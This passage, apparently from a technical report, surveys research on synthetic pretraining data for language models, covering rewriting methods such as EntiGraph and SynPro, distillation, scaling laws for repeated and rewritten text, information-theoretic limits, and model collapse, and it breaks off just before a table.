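The two men never appear in the same sentence in the original. Five items form ten pairs and ten groups of three, so even a short document can produce a lot of text.

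The researchers applied this to 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo expanded them 350-fold, to 455 million tokens, and Llama 3 8B trained on the result for two passes, along with some ordinary web text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the texts, answered without access to them, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original texts slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on repeated paraphrases raised it, but so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

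Much of what the model learned must have come from the books, since GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the same questions without them. But every generated page also relied on GPT-4's skill at reading and explaining. When the books were available, looking things up worked better than EntiGraph training alone. The original Llama model scored 60.4% with a search system that retrieved relevant passages, and adding EntiGraph training raised this to 62.6%.

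EntiGraph draws connections within one document at a time. *WRAP++* (2026) extends the idea across documents by following links between web pages and generating questions that require facts from both linked pages. When the researchers paired pages at random instead, the generator invented connections, and the results were barely better than those from rewriting single pages.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, generated training text without an outside model. They trained a model on a fixed collection of documents and searched the collection for pairs on similar subjects, keeping those above a similarity threshold. They then trained the same model to write one document of a pair when given the other. Finally, they gave it documents from the collection and used what it wrote as extra training text for a new model. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually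 Self-Improving AI* (2026), which also covers EntiGraph, presents the method as a way for a model to improve its own pretraining without learning from a finished assistant.

The main tests used a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the method with repeating the documents 20 times. The last column shows the results of training on as much distinct text as the researchers had, up to 20 times the original amount.

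| Distinct text | Total training tokens | Synthetic tokens | Accuracy with repetition | Accuracy with synthetic text | Accuracy with more real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 50 billion | 1 trillion | 125 billion | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |

Synthetic text closed a little under half of the gap in each case. The final models in the comparison trained on the same number of tokens, but this doesn't count the compute used to generate the synthetic text.

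Because the model was free to write something new, some of what it wrote was wrong. Given a forum post complaining about the espresso at a San Diego café, it wrote an article calling the café the best in the city. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents. More source text appears to have made the generator more accurate, so a developer with very little text, who needs the method most, would get the least reliable output.

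### Adapting the rewriter to the model

A fixed set of rewrites loses value as the model learns what is in it. Yu and Xiong's SynPro therefore updates the rewriter during training. It starts with a limited body of web text and a 1-billion-parameter rewriter that can paraphrase a page or turn it into questions, comparisons or explanations. The model trains on originals and rewrites until its loss stops improving. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the rewriter, its new rewrites are added to the old ones, and training resumes. The process stopped helping after about three rounds.

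Three scores guide the rewriter. The first measures how clear the writing is, and the second measures how well it agrees with the source page. The third is higher for text whose loss falls when the current model trains briefly on a separate reference set. Such a drop suggests that the text contains something useful the model hasn't learned yet.

The score for agreement matters because small models are unreliable rewriters. The share of the rewriter's questions and answers that were faithful to the page rose from 34.8% to 96.1% after this training. In a 400-million-parameter model, SynPro closed 79% of the gap between training on repeated text and training on unlimited fresh text. Without the score for agreement, it closed only 39%.

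With larger models, SynPro closed the whole gap between training on repeated text and training on distinct text. A 2-billion-parameter model given 4 billion tokens of web text, a tenth of what the Chinchilla law prescribes, averaged 54.5% with repetition and 58.6% with SynPro, compared with 57.8% when trained on 69.9 billion distinct tokens. As with FinePhrase, the gain was uneven. On HellaSwag, the model scored 53.9% with SynPro and 56.5% with distinct text, so rewriting did not fully replace the variety of natural prose.

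SynPro also relied on more than the 4 billion tokens. The rewriter had been pretrained separately, other models judged its output, and the reference set was FLAN, a collection of instruction-following tasks that resemble the tests more than web pages do. The result shows how much value a good rewriter can draw from a small body of text, but some of what the model learned may have come from these other sources.

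### Distillation from a stronger model

Kim and colleagues used distillation to compress an ensemble, but developers more often use it to transfer skills from a large finished model to a smaller or newer one. The developer collects problems, has the finished model write answers with its reasoning, discards answers that fail a check where one exists, and trains the new model on the rest. The problems come from natural data or are based on it. Hugging Face did nearly all the post-training of SmolLM3, a small open model, on text from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

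Developers now put such data into pretraining too. In one of Nvidia's methods, a model reads a science passage and writes a hard question inspired by it. A model then answers the question without seeing the passage, so it has to reason from what it has already learned instead of copying. Nvidia made 9 million of these examples across eight fields. Tramel also reports an experiment by Akter and colleagues (2025) with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Making 20% of the mix reasoning data raised its coding score from 40.9% to 49.9%. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on reasoning data scored 32.4% on a harder coding test, compared with 13.2% for the baseline.

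The weakness of distillation is that the teacher's ability limits the student's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that generated text can be seven times as effective as real text at first, but that the student's progress soon levels off near the teacher's performance. Distillation would therefore help weaker models catch up but do little to improve on the best ones, unless developers use something other than the teacher, such as a test suite, to judge which answers are good.

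When a separate model generates the training text, some of the gain may come from distillation, so it is hard to tell how much comes from the rewriting itself. Niklaus and colleagues found gains of about five points in student models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, and rewriters with under 2 billion parameters were enough. A rewriter that small can't have passed on much general ability to a larger student. But the rewriters had trained on far more text than the students' 21 billion tokens, so they could still have passed on knowledge.

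### How much training text is synthetic?

Developers who publish details now report trillions of synthetic tokens, though some of these figures also include filtered web pages.

| Model or dataset | Year | Total tokens | Disclosed synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-CC (dataset) | 2024 | 6.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion, or 30% |
| Phi-4 | 2024 | not given here | about 40% of the mix |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | "trillions", according to Tramel |
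| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 23 trillion | at least 0.5 trillion, all reasoning data |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | 40% to 50% of the mix |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | about 20 trillion | part of a 46% share that also includes filtered web pages |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | part of a 70% share taken from Nvidia's data |

The most detailed account is of Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion generated tokens, made up of about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* says more than 10 trillion tokens of the same 20-trillion-token mix are synthetic. DatologyAI prepared the data described in both accounts, and neither explains the difference.

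Nvidia's rewrites are used well beyond its own models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists two groups of synthetic web pages and three sets of synthetic instruction-style text among its sources. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web pages together made up 49% of the first three quarters of training and 38% of the rest. Nvidia releases much of this data, and about 70% of the training set for *Motif 3* came from Nvidia's releases. A developer can therefore train on a large amount of synthetic text without generating any, and several models can pick up the same patterns from one rewriting model.

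The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. *BeyondWeb* lists GPT-5 and Grok among the models whose developers have reported using synthetic data or gaining from it, but gives no amounts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish how many synthetic tokens their largest training runs use, or how many of those come from rewriting and how many from distillation. In the models with published figures, most of the synthetic text made by a known method is rewritten web pages, so its supply still depends on the stock of human writing.

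## How much data does a unit of compute buy?

Each additional unit of compute yields less training data than the last, and two studies from 2026 measured how quickly the yield falls. In July, Qin and colleagues estimated how much fresh text a developer can replace by repeating and rewriting existing text. In October, Roberts and colleagues also counted the compute needed to write the new text. The two studies seem to disagree about large models. Qin and colleagues project that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion parameters, while Roberts and colleagues report gains at 22 billion.

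### The ceiling on derived text

Qin and colleagues trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on between 30 million and 30 billion fresh tokens. They then added up to 120 billion tokens derived from that text. Some runs repeated the original text, and in others SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, rewrote each document up to 16 times as questions, mathematics, lists of frequently asked questions or tables.

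The total value of the derived text levelled off however much of it they added. They describe this with two formulas, in which η is again the value of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh one:

η = (R\*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

R\* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

Here r is the number of derived tokens per fresh token, so for repetition it is the number of extra passes. R\* is the saturation ceiling, the maximum amount of fresh text that derived text can replace, as a multiple of the original. D/N is fresh tokens per parameter. K, ρ and σ are constants, fitted separately for repetition and rewriting. The 2023 repetition formula has the same form but uses a single ceiling, about 15, for every model. In the newer runs, using a single ceiling increased the prediction error by about 40%.

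For repetition, the fitted constants are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For a 3-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, or 60 billion tokens, they give:

ln R\* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(3 × 10^9) ≈ 0.72

R\* ≈ 2.1

Repetition can therefore add the equivalent of at most 2.1 times the original text, or about 124 billion tokens. For rewriting, the constants are 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30, and the same calculation gives 0.09. The ceiling falls as models grow and as fresh text becomes more plentiful:

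| Model size | Repetition, 20 tokens per parameter | Rewriting, 20 tokens per parameter | Repetition, 2 tokens per parameter | Rewriting, 2 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 | 10.5 | 24 |
| 3 billion | 2.1 | 0.09 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| 70 billion | 0.6 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

The first formula also implies that, after r derived tokens per fresh one, the next derived token is worth e^(−r/R\*) of a fresh token. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this value is 0.23 after three extra passes, so adding the equivalent of one fresh token then takes over four times as much training compute as it did at the start. For a 70-billion-parameter model at the same ratio, the value drops to 0.17 after a single extra pass.

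Only the first row of the table lies within the range of the experiments. The other rows are extrapolations, the last to a model more than a hundred times larger. Varying only σ across its 95% confidence interval, with the repetition ceiling at 600 million parameters held fixed, gives a ceiling at 70 billion parameters of about 0.3 to 0.8.

Qin and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting the law to their two smallest model sizes and predicting the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, or 5% once they included models of 60 million parameters in the fit. For the 3-billion-parameter model above, the law implies that unlimited repetition would cut the loss by about 6% in total. The prediction errors partly cancel in a comparison between two runs of the same model, but they still leave the larger predictions very uncertain. In contrast, Yan and colleagues proved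 in 2025 that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the benefit from reusing data grows with scale.

In this scheme, a run goes from compute-bound to data-bound when adding derived text no longer helps. If fresh text wouldn't help either, the run is model-bound, and the developer needs a larger model. In runs with 30 million parameters, the fastest way to lower the loss was at first to add compute, then to add compute and fresh text equally, and finally to add mostly fresh text.

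Because the ceiling falls with size, larger models spend less of their training in the compute-bound regime. In the extreme case of the developer with 10^26 FLOP and 1.83 trillion tokens, the newer formula gives a repetition ceiling of about 0.5 for a model of 0.91 trillion parameters, so repetition could add the equivalent of less than 1 trillion tokens. Under the 2023 formula, nine extra passes added about 12 trillion. The model is 1,500 times larger than any in the newer experiments, so the gap between the two estimates is better evidence that the rate is uncertain than that either figure is right.

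Repetition also did better than rewriting in most of the table. The comparison is fair because Qin and colleagues tuned the weight decay and used much stronger settings for heavy repetition. At 20 tokens per parameter, rewriting had a clearly higher ceiling only for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly ahead above 190 million. Rewriting did best when text was very scarce. Even at the projected cutoff of 7 billion parameters, the formula predicts that a model with a tenth of Chinchilla's text can still gain the equivalent of one more copy of its corpus.

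### What it costs to write the text

Qin and colleagues treated the rewrites as free. Roberts and colleagues charge for them:

C = 6ND + 4N_r × s × D

N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter, D the total number of training tokens and s the share of them that are rewrites. Dividing the second term by the first gives the cost of writing as a fraction of the cost of training:

(2/3) × s × N_r/N

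The cost therefore depends mainly on how large the rewriter is compared with the model it writes for.

| Rewriter | Model being trained | Share of rewrites | Compute added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 22 billion | 32% | 1.6% |
| Same size as the model | any | 50% | 33% |
| Same size as the model | any | 71% | 47% |
| 7 billion parameters | 1 billion | 33% | about 155% |

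These figures leave out the compute that trained the rewriter. They also assume that each rewrite is as long as its source and that generation uses chips as efficiently as training does. Generation is often slower because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Processing many documents at once reduces this problem.

Roberts and colleagues combine this cost with a different scaling law:

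L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(s) + F

Here D counts natural and rewritten tokens equally. The floor E is constant in the Chinchilla law, but here it depends on the share of rewrites. F, adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, is a penalty for repeating natural text and is zero when nothing repeats.

In the July law, a rewritten token is worth at most one fresh token, so rewriting can never beat an unlimited supply of the original text. Rewriting can do so in the October law because the floor, E(s), now reflects how poorly the training mixture matches the test text. Adding rewrites lowers the floor if they cover some of the test text better than the original pages do, until the loss of natural text outweighs the benefit.

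### Rewriting when natural text is plentiful

In the first of their two experiments, Roberts and colleagues had more natural text than any run could use. It came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the rewrites came from FinePhrase, which SmolLM2 generated from the same pages. The researchers trained about 600 models with up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP each, fitted the law, and used it to choose the mixture for a run 33 times larger.

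The best share of rewrites rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. The rewriter stayed the same size while the models grew, so producing the rewrites took up a shrinking part of the compute budget. The table gives the loss of four 22-billion-parameter models, each trained on 76 billion tokens at 10^22 FLOP. Loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the test text, so lower is better. The general text loss is the average over the 16 sources in a test collection called Paloma.

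| Share of rewrites | General text | Mathematics | Code | Accuracy on question tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.061 | 1.328 | 1.042 | 61.9% |
| 32% | 0.983 | 0.842 | 0.587 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.568 | 62.0% |
| 100% | 1.052 | 0.800 | 0.529 | 59.4% |

The predicted share performed best of the four on general text, and its loss was within 1.1% of the forecast. The fitted law implies that a model trained only on natural text at this budget would need about five times as many tokens to match the best mixture. A second fit to a larger set of runs gave an estimate of twelve times, with a 95% interval of 6 to 45. The rewrites added only 1.6% to the compute, so under either estimate a small amount of extra compute would replace a very large amount of natural text.

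Much of that value came from outside the corpus. SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, using about eleven times the compute of the 22-billion-parameter run. Its training text included a lot of mathematics and code, which FineWeb-Edu largely lacks. Programming languages alone account for a third of the gain on general text. On C4, a standard collection of web pages, the loss was 0.828 with rewrites and 0.827 without. Accuracy on the question tests barely changed.

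Better source text also reduced the gain. In smaller runs, Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, the stronger web dataset. The best share of rewrites fell to about 8%, even without counting the compute used to write them. Adding rewrites lowered the loss floor by only 0.006 bits per byte, compared with 0.082 on FineWeb-Edu.

With 32% rewrites in its training data, the 22-billion-parameter model had a lower loss than its rewriter, SmolLM2, on 10 of the 16 sources, although SmolLM2 was still slightly ahead on average, at 0.972. The model trained without rewrites beat SmolLM2 on 6. These comparisons use the instruction-following version of SmolLM2, which predicts ordinary text less well than the base version. Against the base version, the model with rewrites was ahead on only 3 sources. The rewriter's performance is clearly not a strict limit on the new model's, but in this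 experiment the new model was also almost thirteen times the rewriter's size.

### Rewriting a fixed corpus

The second experiment is closer to the situation of a leading developer, which has limited text and no stronger model to write more. Roberts and colleagues fixed the corpus at 5 billion tokens and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on one pass over the corpus. A model trained only to predict text doesn't follow instructions, so they then trained the rewriter on 4,000 samples that GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, produced by rewriting 1,000 documents. The samples totaled only 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much outside knowledge.

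These rewriters were poor. When two other models compared their output with SmolLM2's, even the 3-billion-parameter rewriter would have won only 39% of the time. It and the smaller rewriters sometimes made arithmetic mistakes and invented details. Yet at every model size, training on a mix of the rewrites and the original text gave a lower loss on general text than the best run on the original alone. The models trained on this mix also consistently beat the rewriters, which had the same number of parameters and were trained on the same corpus.

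The best share of rewrites again rose with compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 13% when the total budget equalled three passes over the corpus and 71% when it equalled 24. The main reason here was that training on natural text alone gave worse results after about three passes, so larger budgets required other training text. At the largest budget, the best run used about 58 billion rewritten tokens and nearly five passes over the original text, and generating the rewrites took a third of the total compute.

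Rewrites helped the 3-billion-parameter model with mathematics and code at every budget. On general questions, natural text alone was slightly better until the budget exceeded six passes' worth of compute. That threshold was nine passes for the 1-billion-parameter model, and at 550 million parameters natural text was best at every budget but one. Larger models started to benefit sooner on these general questions, contrary to the trend in the July study, but their rewriters were also larger.

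More compute still ran into diminishing returns. These are the lowest losses that the fitted law gives for the 3-billion-parameter model, choosing the best share of rewrites each time:

| Total compute, in passes over the corpus | Lowest loss | Improvement from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.199 | |
| 6 | 1.175 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 1.163 | 0.012 |
| 24 | 1.159 | 0.004 |

The measured losses also fell more slowly at larger budgets. The best run reached about 1.169 with a budget of 21 passes and 1.165 with 24. The fit's typical error of 0.015 is larger than the last two improvements, so the fit can't show exactly where the curve levels off. But most of the gain had come by 12 passes' worth of compute, and doubling the budget again lowered the loss very little.

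### How far the two studies disagree

Roberts and colleagues present their 22-billion-parameter result as evidence against the July projection that rewriting stops helping at 7 billion parameters, but the result doesn't test that projection directly. The projection concerns what a developer can get from a fixed corpus, while the 22-billion-parameter run had unlimited natural text and a rewriter that could add information the corpus didn't contain.

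The two studies mostly agree on the fixed-corpus experiment, which is the better test. A 3-billion-parameter model with 5 billion tokens has only 1.7 tokens per parameter, a severe shortage. For that case, the formula from Qin and colleagues puts the ceiling for rewriting at 3.9 times the corpus, so it also predicts a large gain that eventually levels off.

They still disagree about which method is better, since the same formula gives repetition a ceiling of 5.9. Differences in rewriters probably don't explain this. The July study used SmolLM2, which wrote better than the rewriters in the fixed-corpus experiment. Two other differences probably matter more:

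- **The test text.** Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out pages from the training corpus, which more of the same corpus naturally suits best. Paloma includes social media and code, where rewrites can fill gaps in a collection of educational pages.
- **The training settings.** Roberts and colleagues tuned theirs on a small model reading fresh text. The July study tuned them for repetition as well, which makes repetition a stronger competitor.

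Rewriting should therefore help a model less with predicting more of the same web text than with answering mathematics questions. The July study did find that loss on its held-out text predicted test scores equally well for repetition and rewriting, but only in models of up to 600 million parameters.

### Two earlier estimates

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta (2025) found a larger speed-up in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mix with one third rewrites reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewrites alone was no faster than training on web text. Training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse, although a mix with one third textbooks overtook web text after about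 20 billion tokens.

The speed-up depends on two favourable choices. The web text was unfiltered, so picking better pages might have produced some of the same gain. The comparison also left out the compute used for rewriting. For a 1-billion-parameter model, having a 7-billion-parameter rewriter produce a third of the text takes about one and a half times as much compute as the training itself. Counting the rewriting would reduce the compute saving to between two and four times, unless several training runs shared the rewrites.

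The best share for Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30% at every scale tested, close to the 32% in the later study, but the 8% for DCLM shows that 30% isn't a general rule. Kang and colleagues also estimated that mixtures with rewrites have a lower loss floor than web text alone, which supports the approach in the October law. Their fitted curves suggest that larger models tolerate a smaller share of synthetic text, which gives some support to the July study on model size.

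The other estimate concerns training on a specific skill. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, built a system called SynthLLM to turn web pages about mathematics into questions and answers. A 123-billion-parameter model wrote the questions and a 72-billion-parameter model answered them. The researchers then trained existing models of 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on the results, and fitted this law to their error rate on MATH, a test of competition problems:

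error = B/(D_l + D^b) + E

D is the amount of synthetic text, and D_l represents what the model learned about mathematics in pretraining. The law correctly predicted the error at the largest amount tested, 4.5 billion tokens, where the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3% of the problems.

Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM*, a summary of the work for a wider audience, lists as a key finding that performance levels off at 300 billion tokens. Nobody trained a model on that much of the data. The figure extends the fitted curve to 67 times the largest dataset:

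| Model | 4.5 billion tokens (measured) | 300 billion (predicted) | 1 trillion (predicted) | 4 trillion (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 60.0% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 71.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

At 1 trillion tokens, the smaller model overtakes the larger one. This is hard to believe when both models are from the same family and trained on the same data, and it suggests that the curves are unreliable at that scale. The plateau also applies only to fine-tuning on one subject, so it isn't a general limit on synthetic text.

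Each answer token took about 144 billion FLOP to generate, as much as training the 8-billion-parameter model on it for all three passes. Generating the questions took additional compute.

### What changes the rate

The generation method can greatly change how much useful synthetic data a set of documents yields. Qin, Dong and colleagues generated up to 300,000 questions from 2,000 documents. Rephrasing the questions already in the documents, or rewriting them for different imaginary people, soon stopped helping. When the generator instead listed the concepts in the documents and combined them in new ways, accuracy was still rising at 150 questions per document.

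Text also helps more when it targets what a model has yet to learn. Yu and Xiong measured how much distinct text a model would need to reach the same test scores in a single pass. With a tenth of the Chinchilla amount of text, their adaptive rewriter was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much distinct text as repetition was. The 5.2 came from the 400-million-parameter model, for which the best fixed rewriter was worth about 1.7 times as much as repetition. Some of the adaptive rewriter's advantage may reflect the instruction-following tasks that guided it, but the gap is too wide to treat rewriting as one method with one rate.

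Using a larger rewriter helps much less. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter was better than a 3-billion-parameter one, but that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes produced worse text. In the fixed-corpus experiment, Roberts and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter model rewrites from the 3-billion-parameter rewriter. The best mixture closed at most 22% of the gap between the two model sizes.

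If small rewriters are good enough, writing synthetic data takes only a small share of the compute at the largest scales. The developer with 1.83 trillion tokens needs about 16.5 trillion more to reach Chinchilla's ratio. A 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter could write them for about 10^23 FLOP, or 0.1% of the 10^26 FLOP budget, while a rewriter as large as the model would use 60%. With the small rewriter, the benefit depends mainly on how much a ninth rewrite of the same page still improves a very large model. None of these fixed-corpus experiments used a model with more than 3 billion parameters.

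## Can a model learn anything new from text that models wrote?

The gains from rewriting seem to conflict with a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let W be some part of the world, X the data that people have recorded about it, and Y the text that a computer produces from X. Then:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Paraphrasing, translating and random sampling all count as processing, so none of them can give Y more information about W than X had. A similar rule holds for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. Running a program on some data can raise that length by little more than the program's own length.

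X must include everything that shaped Y. When SmolLM2 rewrites a web page, X is the page plus everything SmolLM2 trained on. A developer's model can therefore learn a lot from a stronger model's text without violating the inequality. The objection is more serious for a leading developer, whose generator has learned only from data the developer already owns. Roberts and colleagues' fixed-corpus experiment came close to that case, and the rewrites still helped.

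### Implied content and limited compute

The inequality limits how much information a text contains, but a learner with limited compute can use only part of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined the usable part as:

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

V is the set of prediction methods the learner can run. H_V(Z) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any of them achieves when predicting Z without X, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest error with X. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains everything about the sender's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the older sense but makes nearly all of it usable. If V includes every possible method, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information and the inequality applies again.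 *Data Checklist* (2024) therefore argues that this doesn't violate the theorem, since processing only makes existing information easier to use.

Multiplication works the same way. Two rules define it for whole numbers:

a × 0 = 0

a × (b + 1) = a × b + a

These rules imply every multiplication table, but finding 347 × 862 directly from them takes 862 additions. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't do all those additions before writing the first digit of 299,114. A short program can apply the rules in advance and write out all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. The table contains nothing that the rules don't imply, but a model that trains on it can learn to multiply much faster than by applying the rules directly, because the program has already done work that the model could not have done while answering.

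Computation doesn't always produce something learnable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

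| Rule | Behavior of the cells | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Simple repeating pattern | Error quickly reached its minimum |
| 30 | Apparently random | No progress |
| 54 | Moving patterns that interact | Error kept falling with more compute |

All three datasets took the same compute to generate, but only the one from rule 54 gave the models much to learn. The compute a developer uses to generate data is therefore a poor guide to the data's value.

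Finzi and colleagues call the amount of learnable structure in a dataset its epiplexity. They define it using the program that can predict the data within a given compute limit and has the smallest total of its own length and the bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the correction bits measure what still looks random to a learner with that much compute.

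Epiplexity depends on the learner as well as the data. In another experiment with rule 54, models with little compute learned a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain compute budget, the best approach was to work through the steps one at a time. Epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data.

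A model can also learn a skill that the generator never used. A program can multiply 89 by 97 and write "8633 = 89 × 97", but a model must factor 8633 to predict the right-hand side. Finzi and colleagues observed this in a simpler task. A program produced sequences of eight symbols from a random table of how often each symbol follows another, and showed the model only part of the table. The trained models used the visible part and estimated the rest from the sequence, which the program never had to do because it had the whole table.

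Even the order of the same data can matter. One model was trained on chess games with the final position before the moves, and another with the moves first. The model that saw the position first was later better at estimating which side was ahead. Working backward from the position seems to have required a better understanding of the board. But epiplexity doesn't measure how useful the structure is, so data with high epiplexity may still not help with a particular task.

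### How repeated training loses rare cases

The programs in those experiments followed their rules perfectly, but language models make mistakes, and the mistakes can build up when each model trains on the previous one's output. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety "model collapse."

Suppose that 60% of the documents in a collection cover one topic, 30% a second, 9% a third and 1% a fourth. A very simple model learns only how common each topic is:

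1. Draw 100 documents at random.
2. Set the model's probability for each topic to that topic's share of the 100 documents.
3. Have the model generate 100 new documents, discard the old ones, and return to step 2.

If a topic has a share q, the chance that none of the 100 documents covers it is (1 − q)^100. For the rarest topic, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A topic missing from one sample gets a probability of zero, so the model never generates it again. The table shows the chance that a topic has disappeared after a given number of samples.

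| Original share | After 1 sample | After 2 samples | After 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 53% | 84% |
| 9% | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 30% | almost zero | almost zero | under 1% |

The procedure isn't biased toward common topics. A rare topic can become more common, and its average share over many runs stays at 1%. But a topic that disappears can't return, and rare topics start closer to disappearing. After enough rounds only one topic remains, and the chance that it is the one that was largest at the start is 60%, the same as that topic's original share.

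*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the problem to wide attention. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output varies little and barely resembles the original data. The example above contains only sampling error. Real models can also err because they are too limited to represent the data, or because training does not find the best version of the model. The researchers also proved that late collapse is certain when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to samples of a fixed size from the previous curve. The curve's width shrinks to zero, and its expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

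Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. Each generation continued 64-token passages from its training set, and the next generation trained on those continuations. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 115 before any training on the articles and 34 after training on the real ones. Later generations trained only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly, although those models trained for ten epochs instead of five.

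Several choices made collapse likely. Each generation's text replaced the previous generation's, nobody filtered the output, and the models wrote by searching for highly probable continuations, which favors common phrasing. By contrast, developers who rewrite web pages start each rewrite from a human document and usually keep the originals in the training mix.

### Adding synthetic data without discarding the old

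If the developer in the topic example keeps the original 100 documents, the rarest topic can become less common but can't disappear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied this change using linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In each round, the latest model generates a new batch of data as large as the original dataset. The table gives the calculated error after n rounds, as a multiple of the first model's error.

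| What happens to the data | Error after n rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each new batch replaces the last | n | 10 |
| New batches replace all earlier data and grow each round | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.9 |
| New batches join all earlier data | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data at that point, and the error is a squared quantity, so the noise in that batch adds only 1/i² to the error. *Context Collapse* (2026) proved that replacement fails and accumulation succeeds with probability one, while earlier proofs covered only averages.

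Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same difference in language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained these on TinyStories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. Loss on test stories rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, and stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The error of a model that generates images of faces still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses disappeared from the images.

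A model can avoid collapse without learning anything new. After ten rounds of accumulation, the regression model has trained on ten times as much data as the first model, but its error is still 55% higher, so a developer short of data gains nothing from the extra compute.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

Part of the disagreement about model collapse is over its definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it when a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Accumulation prevents collapse under the first definition but can easily fail to under the second. The second definition matters more for deciding whether synthetic data can make up for a shortage of natural data.

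Studies from 2025 and 2026 also make different assumptions about new human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assumed that none arrives after the first round, but people keep writing on the web, and their text mixes with text from models. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied this case for a bell curve in any number of dimensions. In each round, a new batch of real and generated samples joins the existing data, and nobody can tell which samples are real.

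They proved that the fitted curve approaches the true one if and only if the following sum grows without limit over the rounds:

(real share of the new batch) × (new batch as a share of all data so far)

With equal batches, the second factor falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the round number. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any fixed share of real data, however small, is enough. The real share can even shrink toward zero if it falls as slowly as 1/ln t, but not if it falls as fast as 1/√t. With no new real data, the average squared error in the curve's center stays between one and two times its starting value.

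In practice, a small real share can make progress extremely slow. This table gives the increase in total data needed to halve that error, once the process has run for a long time:

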